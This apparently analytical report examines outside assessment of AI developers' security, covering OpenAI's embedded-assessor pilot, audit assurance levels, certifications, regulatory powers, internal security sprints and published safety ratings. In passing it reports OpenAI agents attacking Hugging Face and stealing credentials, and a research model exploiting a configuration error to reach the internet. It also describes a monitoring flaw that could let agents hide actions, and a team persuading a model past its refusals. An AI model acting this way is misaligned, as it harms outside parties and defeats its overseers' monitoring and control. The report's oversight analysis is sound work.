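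Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager kept a test running after an alert. Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or a document that proves it, and the best document might be a Slack message that Apollo can't open. Readers of its report might then learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, but that is still more useful than saying nothing, because a court or a journalist could ask about it.

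OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company agreed not to withhold data merely because it looks bad. This promise is valuable but hard to enforce, since Apollo can't inspect what it doesn't receive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

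Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. The full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, so the committee will get at least one report that executives didn't write. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

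The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of the restrictions on Transluce. Unreleased OpenAI research models carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had failed to catch bad behaviour in a similar model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

OpenAI's protocols have a section on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, usually a waiting time before someone can move between the assessor and the company. Some assessors already have ties to OpenAI. Apollo has done joint research with it, and thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down, which counts in its favour, but OpenAI's interest in buying it still makes it an odd choice of independent assessor.

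### "Employee-like access"

In September, after Anthropic had pledged to let in embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR found many safety researchers who thought the pilot fell far short of this. In NPR's report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, one of the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx asked people to imagine an employee who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

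OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally.

The reply answers part of the criticism. A first pilot can reasonably be limited, and it would be inconsistent to criticise OpenAI for letting its own staff read too much and then demand that outside assessors read everything. Under the principle of least privilege, an assessor should get only the access the task requires. But OpenAI can veto the task and also decides what access it requires. Someone investigating whether managers ignored warnings would need access to Slack, for example, but none of the four assessors has that job. Thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety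 practices.

OpenAI appears to have broken Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, even though it has reason to stay on good terms with the company. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also say it is retreating from the promise. They may hold a grudge, but they know how the company works with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack.

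Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if its subject has the final say on much of what the investigators see. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The article is right about who chooses the questions, but it gives too little weight to the assessors' freedom to reach unfavourable conclusions and to report what OpenAI withheld.

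Apollo has already complained about its access. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If the article is accurate, Apollo may not be able to answer its own questions about how models behave in daily use. The complaint also suggests that the right to complain works, since readers know about the limits months before the final report.

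Anthropic pledged employee-level access first, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, repeated in December that independent evaluators should be able to see developers' internal systems. Anthropic has promised more access than OpenAI is providing, but it doesn't appear to have published terms as detailed as those for OpenAI's pilot, so outsiders can't compare the two programmes rule by rule. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to a list of models, dates and restrictions, and they need the same from Anthropic before crediting it with wider access.

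### Whether anyone examines corporate security

None of the four assessors is checking how OpenAI protects itself. All four could report that its models were well behaved even if an intruder had used a forum login to copy the company's training methods.

The pilot touches on one of the attackers a developer faces, its own software agents. Apollo will look for attempts by models to undermine controls during internal use. In September, OpenAI had described a wider scope for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted them to test how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes under realistic conditions. That scope would still have left out suppliers, employees and ordinary hackers.

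An earlier exercise came closer. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They could read internal code and documentation, under escort and on OpenAI's devices. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several flaws, and that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards. The researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not say where OpenAI had removed something. The November terms improve on this last point for Apollo and Transluce.

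Other outside work has examined products or models. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) says the testers found two new flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over a session. This was security testing, but of only one product. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered whole companies, but it dealt with how capable their internal models were and how the companies used and monitored them. METR could disclose only the non-public facts that the companies approved.

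However, security reviews have apparently put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, according to a December 4 report in the Financial Times. A Reuters summary, published in Daily Sabah as *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify the report. Like most of the coverage, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) emphasises the danger from states.

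That danger follows from the scale, since protection against leading states starts only at SL4. A rating "just below" level 3 is more worrying, because a company there may not be able to keep its weights from a criminal group or one of its own employees. But the summaries don't identify the reviewers or describe their evidence, so the rating can't replace a published audit.

### What a security audit would examine

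In an audit, a party independent of the company examines it against a stated standard, using evidence that isn't public. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of AI developers cover four kinds of risk: misuse of models, unintended behaviour, weak information security (including theft of a model or of users' data), and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each risk, the auditor would check the company's own claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

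The paper calls for assessing the whole organisation. Testing a single component can mislead, because harm often arises where components meet. In the Hacktron intrusion, for example, the danger was in the login that connected the forum to OpenAI's code repository. An auditor who tested only the repository might have found it well protected, and one who tested only the forum might have called it unimportant.

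Under the paper's definition of independence, auditors would belong to a different company, disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing developers and working for one. They would also choose their own methods and widen the investigation if they found something unexpected. OpenAI's assessors have only some of this freedom, because they have to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed access.

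The proposed access covers staff interviews, records of how managers and directors make decisions, and the internals of models. The access would be deeper when the conclusions have to be more certain, and the paper defines four levels of certainty, called AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). An assurance level describes how far an outsider can rely on the auditor's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company has poor security. These levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels, which describe how strong an attacker the company could withstand.

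The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, and people from an insurance start-up and a certification company. All of them could gain work or influence if auditing became common. That is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, although the argument that companies shouldn't assess themselves doesn't depend on who makes it.

### "Only approved staff can copy the weights"

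If a developer hires an auditor to check this claim, the auditor first has to make it precise. "The weights" should include backups, unfinished versions and copies on test servers. "Approved" requires a list and someone who decides who is on it. "Staff" leaves out suppliers and software agents, so the claim could be literally true even if an administrator at a cloud provider can copy all the weights.

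At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. For example, the company might provide a policy that names 40 approved people and a list of the accounts that can read the main weight store. If the two lists match, the auditor can report that the company's documents about that store are consistent, but would miss a forgotten backup or an account left off the list.

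In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at the whole organisation. The auditor could take the list of accounts directly from the system that controls access, and might find 63 accounts, of which 40 belong to the approved people, 12 to programs, 8 to employees who have changed jobs and 3 to a supplier's administrators. The auditor could then choose which engineers to interview and ask them where else copies of the weights exist. With the company's permission, the auditor could also log in as an ordinary engineer and try to copy a harmless file stored under the same protections as the weights. If the copy succeeds and no alarm goes off, the company's claim is false.

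The developer could still cheat at this level by hiding a second store or editing its logs before the auditor arrives. At AAL-3 the auditor assumes less, and at AAL-4 can rule out significant deception by the developer. For the weights, this might require recording devices that the developer can't alter on every connection out of the data centre. Brundage and colleagues say neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

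OpenAI's pilot doesn't fit neatly on this scale. Some of its access is deeper than outsiders usually get, but it lacks the company-wide view that AAL-2 requires. It provides no assurance for the claim about the weights because nobody is checking that claim.

A true claim can become false the day after the auditor leaves, for example if an engineer gives a new program access to the weights. The paper therefore recommends that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change, with automatic monitoring between audits. The claim also doesn't cover the risk that any of the 40 approved people could steal the weights, so a careful auditor would also ask whether one person can copy the weights alone.

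### Certificates and internal auditors

Companies that buy software often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Both involve outside examiners, but their scope is narrower.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on the controls a company uses to protect a particular service. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year, which makes it much more useful. For example, the examiner might pick 25 new user accounts from that period and check whether a manager approved each one. The company usually shows the report only to customers, under a confidentiality agreement.

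ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that a company has a system for identifying risks, choosing protections, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. It normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

These are worthwhile habits, and a company without them probably has more basic problems than espionage. But the company decides which parts of its business either examination covers. A SOC 2 report on a chatbot for business customers may leave out the research servers and the help forum, so a reader of a report or certificate should first check whether it covers the systems that hold the weights. Neither examination is designed around a specific kind of attacker, as RAND's levels are, so a company can pass both without showing that it could stop a criminal syndicate. The 25 approved accounts don't show this either,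 because a manager may approve access that nobody needs.

Internal auditors are employees who check the work of other departments. In a well-run company, the head of internal audit reports to a committee of the board and doesn't depend on the managers being audited for pay or promotion. Unlike outside auditors, internal auditors are there all year, know which teams repeatedly fail to close old accounts, and can return in a month to see whether anyone has fixed the problem. Using them also exposes fewer of the developer's secrets to outsiders.

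A company employs its internal auditors and normally keeps their reports private, so an outsider can't rely on internal audit alone. An outside auditor can still save time by repeating a sample of the internal auditors' checks. If the internal auditors reported 8 outdated accounts and the outsider found 30, the difference would itself be worth reporting to the board.

### Who can demand evidence

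OpenAI can end or narrow its pilot if the assessors ask awkward questions, unless its contracts prevent it. It would have less control over an assessment by a public authority with legal powers.

The European Commission has the clearest powers of this kind. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this duty by demanding documents and information. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the source code. A developer that refuses, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

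In August the Commission sent requests about security practices, the closest any authority is publicly known to have come to asking about what the pilot leaves out. But its staff have to protect trade secrets and security details, so the public may never see the answers. The duty is also written in terms of the model, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover customers' files or staff chats, such as the Slack messages that Cathedral reportedly reached at Anthropic.

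Illinois's SB 315 would give developers a legal reason to open their records to an independent auditor, which California's SB 53 does not do. How much such an audit reveals will depend on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor only checks whether a developer follows its own published framework, a developer with a modest framework can pass easily. Under the January paper's proposal, the auditor would also compare the framework with the best practice in the industry. The audit also can't reassure outsiders if only the developer receives the report.

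California's auditor registry can help a buyer or an official find out who an auditor is, which is useful because nearly anyone can claim the title. On its own, however, the registry doesn't give auditors access to a company's servers, and being listed doesn't prove that an auditor is competent.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Six companies signed it, including the five developers in this report. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says the pilot supports its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. The pilot probably counts towards that commitment, but its four studies of model behaviour aren't an audit of the company's controls. A signatory could show it takes the accord seriously by naming its auditor, the audit standard and the date of the first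 report.

### Payment, secrets and a shortage of auditors

The usual objection to private audits is that an auditor who depends on a client's fees may go easy on the client. Financial auditing has long had this problem. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it, the United States set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI and urge research into other ways to pay auditors.

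Refusing payment, as Transluce does, only partly solves the problem, because an assessor can depend on access as much as on money. The unpaid reviewers of the Hugging Face attack admitted feeling some of this pressure. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer would help more. For example, all the large developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could assign the auditors.

Developers object that audits expose their secrets to more people, and Reuters has reported that AI companies fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable, since an assessor is one more insider and a list of unfixed flaws would help a spy. It supports restrictions such as those in the summer exercise, where the devices never left OpenAI's premises. It is a weaker argument against security audits themselves, because an auditor checking who can copy the weights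 needs to see permissions and logs and conduct interviews, but doesn't need the weights. Six visitors also add little risk at a company where thousands of employees already have some access.

The shortage of qualified people is the hardest problem to solve quickly. The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. If every large developer needed a full audit each year, the few organisations in this field would have more work than they could handle, or newcomers would do the work badly. The January paper recommends an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialties.

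But the shortage should be less severe for corporate security than for alignment. Banks, cloud providers and weapons manufacturers already hire people who can find old accounts, test alarms and inspect a supplier's connections. Those people would need help with AI agents and with finding all the places where weights could be stored, but they could start checking the claim about the weights now. OpenAI and Anthropic could each hire such a team and publish the assessment's scope, its standard and a redacted result before anyone knows how to prove that a model is aligned.

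## OpenAI tests its defences with its own models

On November 2, 2026, two weeks before it announced the embedded assessors, OpenAI said it was planning its "next internal security sprint". In a sprint, staff briefly put most other work aside to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI's own models will help find them in this one. OpenAI builds some of the best hacking models in the world, so its sprints are a good test of whether such models help a developer protect itself.

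### The plan for November

OpenAI brought in Cathedral, the start-up that had reached Anthropic's internal systems through suppliers' software. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models alongside OpenAI's teams to look for weaknesses and test existing protections, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences*. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, said the researchers would also help assess the fixes. That may be the more useful job, because outsiders have mostly had to take OpenAI's word that its fixes worked.

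It is unclear whether Cathedral is allowed to test the software of OpenAI's suppliers. If it isn't, the sprint would not test the kind of attack route that worked at Anthropic.

OpenAI also raised its bug bounty rewards. KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* reports that average payments for medium, high and critical flaws have more than quadrupled. An exceptional flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or OpenAI's programming interface can earn up to $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses. If Hacktron's $6,500 had risen by the same factor, it would have been at least $26,000. But higher rewards only attract people to the systems they are allowed to test, and OpenAI had excluded the forum where Hacktron started.

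OpenAI announced the sprint after Reuters had asked it to comment on employees' warnings about security, according to the Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. The request is more likely to have affected the date than the plan, because a partnership and a new reward scale probably take longer to arrange than a reply to a reporter. OpenAI may have timed the announcement to have good news to point to. It does not appear to have published any results from the sprint yet.

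### What the earlier sprint achieved

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an earlier sprint, apparently the one that began in August, in which more than 250 people worked on over 100 service areas. Agents helped to list the company's systems and match each one to its code and the team in charge. They then scanned for flaws, tried to reproduce them in disposable copies of the software, passed the flaws to an owner and wrote fixes, while people reviewed the consequential changes.

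OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. But staff were also gathering existing findings into one list, so some of the 53 had probably been waiting for somebody with time to fix them. If so, the total is better evidence of how much 250 people can fix in a day than of the models' abilities.

The models wrote all the patches, and OpenAI reversed only 0.53 percent of the fixes. Of the findings that agents had tested against running software, 0.81 percent were false alarms. But the agents reproduced only 19.5 percent of all findings, partly because it took a lot of work to build test copies that ran properly. OpenAI also found that some fixes engineers had accepted into the code were not yet running on its servers, so attackers could still use those flaws.

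### The engineers who moved to security

According to Reuters, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August. Reuters attributes the figure to one unnamed source, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same share in September. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes a smaller commitment, in which a quarter of the developers were asked to set aside some time. It is therefore unclear how much work the engineers did on security and how long the effort lasted.

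Anthropic started earlier, in April, before it had discovered that its models were breaking into outside organisations. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic says it did this because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Each team had to meet strict criteria, which Anthropic has not published, before going back to its normal work. Most had done so by early summer.

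It has described some of the results. Fewer people and programs have permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default, and internal services check each other's identity. A company could introduce any of these controls without a hacking model. They may help explain why Cathedral got in only through suppliers in October. But Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

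### Stronger models, stricter security

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger protection for more dangerous models. For hacking, "Critical" is the level above "High", and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems.
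- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached this level. That possibility was enough to trigger new requirements under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet these requirements.

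OpenAI added details on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had designed its network controls so that breaking into one system would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It had reduced permanent permissions and now monitored Astra whenever the model used tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs did not yet meet the new standard.

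OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the system. OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run on August 28, after putting the new requirements in place.

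OpenAI was right to act before it had proof, and the delays and monitoring costs suggest it took the rule seriously. But it judges its own compliance, and unlike RAND's levels, the published requirements don't specify how strong an attacker the protections should withstand.

The rule soon failed in practice, at least in part. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training again. It barred internet access and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, calls training without live internet access the responsible approach for now, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release.

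These requirements mostly cover the places where models run. But as models become more capable and valuable, thieves also have more reason to attack staff accounts, chat systems and suppliers, so their security should improve too.

### Why the models could help OpenAI

A developer can use a new model to look for weaknesses in its own systems before anyone else has it. A lead of a few months can make a large difference. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models solved 27 percent of capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles, in August 2025 and 76 percent in November. A company that uses its lead to fix the weaknesses its newest model finds could be ready when attackers get a similar model.

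OpenAI also knows more about its own systems than an outsider does. Its models can read private code, settings and alerts, while an intruder has to guess at much of this or steal it. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman says that AI now sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before people see them. He also asked ChatGPT to check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour, though Brockman thinks many were probably harmless on their own. He is advertising his company's product, but the example shows how little time a basic check now takes.

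Models can also repeat a test whenever the system changes. During the autumn pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environment, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses. Brotli's developers released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This finding is the best public evidence for OpenAI's advantage because it doesn't depend only on OpenAI's word.

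The models can work on a large scale. In mid-October, an unreleased OpenAI model and its supporting software reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system within 30 hours. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that the model and software turned 948 of these flaws into working attacks that give an ordinary user full control, at a cost of $1,279 each.

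### Why they may not help enough

Attackers can buy models nearly as capable as the ones OpenAI uses to test its defences. Hacktron got into OpenAI's code with Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that had been on sale for less than a day. OpenAI gets early access only to its own models, so each release by a rival can give outsiders a tool that OpenAI hasn't yet tested against its own systems. Brockman concedes that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind in hacking skill. OpenAI's restricted models may not be far ahead of its public ones either. On a test of reproducing known flaws, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for vetted defenders, scored 85.6 percent against 81.8 percent for the standard GPT-5.5, SecurityWeek reports. The public version refuses more requests, but Hacktron's researchers showed that a determined team can persuade a model to do what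 it had refused.

Many weaknesses aren't mistakes in code. OpenAI's forum tokens, for example, gave access to too much. Brockman says OpenAI's models look for excessive permissions, but somebody still has to decide which ones to remove. Testing with its own models helps OpenAI even less with suppliers' systems, because it may not be able to see their code or have permission to attack their servers.

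Finding flaws is also much faster than fixing them. The Indian Express cites Google's threat researchers, who counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Somebody, often a volunteer, has to deal with each one. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites research that found that in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects it studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of a year's new code. In June, OpenAI helped such projects in a five-day sprint that found hundreds of issues but added only dozens of patches to their code.

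Even a finished fix may not reach users. Brotli's developers had corrected the faulty code in February without realising that it was a security problem, and did not release a new version at the time. Much the same had happened with the image library behind the Hacktron intrusion. OpenAI cannot benefit from some of its discoveries until other people act.

Agents that defend a company need access to its code, cloud records and internal messages, which gives the company new access to control. They also produce a list of unfixed flaws that would be valuable to a spy. Anthropic says its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. If a model sorts security alerts, an intruder who can fool it may keep people from seeing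 the warning. OpenAI limits some of these risks by giving agents temporary, isolated environments, but it has to set these up correctly for every agent it adds.

On the evidence so far, OpenAI's hacking models give it an advantage in finding flaws in its own code and in the environments that contain its agents. They help less with permissions and least with suppliers. The advantage disappears if attackers find a flaw before OpenAI has deployed the fix, so repairing flaws faster probably matters more than improving the models further.

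### Measurements that would settle it

| Measurement | What it would show | Published so far |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix, from discovery until the repair runs everywhere | Whether repairs keep ahead of attackers | OpenAI: 53 urgent issues closed on one day, but no total or typical time |
| Repeat findings | Whether staff remove the causes of flaws or keep fixing the same mistake | OpenAI: 37 percent duplicates, which are several reports of one flaw, not flaws that came back |
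| Share of intrusions detected | Whether the company would notice a thief | No figure from OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Permissions that nobody needs | Whether access shrinks as the company grows | Anthropic says it reduced permanent access, but gives no numbers |

A company can't use real attacks alone to calculate what share of intrusions it detects, because it doesn't know how many it missed. It can hire a team to stage 20 unannounced break-ins and count how many set off an alarm before the team reports them. Some should go through a supplier or a borrowed staff account. Hacktron and Cathedral provided something like such trials, but two cases at two companies are far too few to calculate a rate.

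The head start could be tested too. Six months after a sprint, an outside team could attack the company's systems with the best hacking model anyone can download by then. The early access would have been worth having if the team found few serious flaws that the company's own models had missed or its staff had left unrepaired. Many such flaws would mean that the company had used its head start to find problems faster than it could repair them.

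Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish these measurements in a form outsiders could compare from year to year, and it is unclear whether Google, Meta or xAI does. Anthropic has a public roadmap with security goals, such as preventing the theft of its models, but the goals don't show what it has achieved. Companies have a fair reason to keep individual weaknesses secret, but publishing a typical repair time for the previous six months would help an attacker very little. OpenAI has promised a technical post about the earlier sprint and could include its typical repair time there.

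## How an outsider can judge a developer's security

Customers, insurers and officials who want to know whether an AI developer is secure usually can't get its repair times or detection rates. They have to rely on other evidence, much of it from people with a stake in the answer. It helps to ask who chose what each piece of evidence would cover and who decided whether to publish it.

### Nine kinds of evidence

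The table starts with the evidence a company controls most and ends with the evidence it controls least.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it can prove | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statements | The company | What the company admits or promises | A true statement can leave out the system or date that matters |
| Certificates | The company sets the scope; an examiner judges | That certain procedures existed in part of the business | Readers assume it covers everything |
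| Policy ratings | Raters choose the questions; the company writes much of the evidence | What a company has promised, compared with its rivals | Clear writing can score as well as good security |
| Findings by paid researchers | The company sets the rules | That a particular way in worked | Failed attempts and off-limits systems stay invisible |
| Press and staff accounts | Sources and editors | That someone saw a problem | Sources may be resentful or out of date |
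| Victims' reports | The victim | That an attack reached the victim, and when | Victims see only their own side and may hide their own mistakes |
| Outside investigations | The investigators, within the access they get | What happened in the records they examined | The company may have chosen those records |
| Court records | The judge and both sides | What internal documents and sworn witnesses say | Allegations look like findings, and a settlement can hide the rest |
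| Official inspections | A public authority | Whether a company broke a rule, or why its defences failed | The findings may stay secret, and the authority may lack power or expertise |

Evidence lower in the table isn't always more accurate. A company knows its own systems better than any reporter does, so its embarrassing admissions are often the best evidence available. One example is OpenAI's account of the alerts it mishandled before the Hugging Face attack.

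But even a frank company report can be incomplete. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had stolen a Hugging Face user's credential in May. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that the agents had compromised two accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as May 13. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, researchers who reviewed the files thought the agents were looking for a way in. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

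Wiedermann-Moeller worked from the traces the agents left outside OpenAI, so he could publish without the company's permission, but he couldn't see whether anyone there had received an alert in May. An invited investigator might have been able to check, if OpenAI had allowed it.

In press accounts, a named source is worth more than an anonymous one because others can question that person later. The rating of OpenAI and Anthropic in December's Financial Times report came from unnamed people. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", Hindustan Times reports. It is unclear whether she saw internal records.

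Companies can answer letters from politicians as they like, even though the letters can look like official inspections. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security lapses. Both companies replied, but according to Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), neither reply was as transparent as the members had demanded.

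### How published ratings work

Two published ratings cover all five companies in this report, but neither measures how hard a company is to break into.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention, 50 percent for a decent treatment with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". At least two other researchers checked each score, and the total was a weighted average.

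Anthropic's framework scored 34 percent overall, OpenAI's 33, Meta's 21, Google DeepMind's 20 and xAI's 16. A framework that combined the best treatment of each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

On "containment", the rating's term for protection against theft of a model, Amazon scored 74 percent, Microsoft 49, Anthropic and OpenAI 40 each, Meta 10 and xAI 0. Amazon did well because it wrote almost three pages about its security and named its encryption standards. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

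A separate criterion covered how clearly each company states its target level of security. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 75 percent, and OpenAI only 10. Meta therefore has a fairly clear target but says little about how it will reach it, while OpenAI describes measures without saying how much security would be enough. On evidence that the measures would be sufficient, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 25 percent each, and Meta and xAI scored 10 or less.

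These figures measure what companies have written, so neither xAI's zero nor Amazon's 74 percent shows how well the company's systems are protected. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company with strong protections it hasn't described can score lower than a weaker company with a detailed framework. A company may also break its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, which gives them more reason to follow those frameworks, but it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

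The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute then averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. This was still the latest edition listed on the Institute's website in early December.

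According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades are based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The Institute also surveyed the nine companies, and five responded.

None of the 37 indicators covers how a company protects its own systems. The bug bounty indicator, for instance, concerns flaws in how models behave. The Institute says it can't assess investment in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Openness is one of the six areas, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more, without making its systems any safer. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before the intrusions by Hacktron and Cathedral and the attack on Hugging Face.

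The Institute took its framework indicators and some of the evidence from SaferAI, so the two ratings don't independently confirm each other. They also disagree in places. Meta finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's rating but well behind it in the Institute's, which covers research and conduct as well as promises.

The ratings are still useful for checking whether a company later weakened a commitment, because Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for each score. Anthropic's scores are out of date because they are for its May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

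### How little the absence of reported thefts proves

The second International AI Safety Report said that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND's examples of leaked weights from Meta and Mistral don't contradict this, because people who had received those weights legitimately seem to have passed them on. But a theft becomes public only if somebody detects it and somebody reveals it, so there may have been thefts that were never made public.

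Let d be the probability that someone has detected a theft by now, and r the probability that a detected theft becomes public. The chance that a theft has become public is dr, so the chance of no public report after a theft is 1 − dr.

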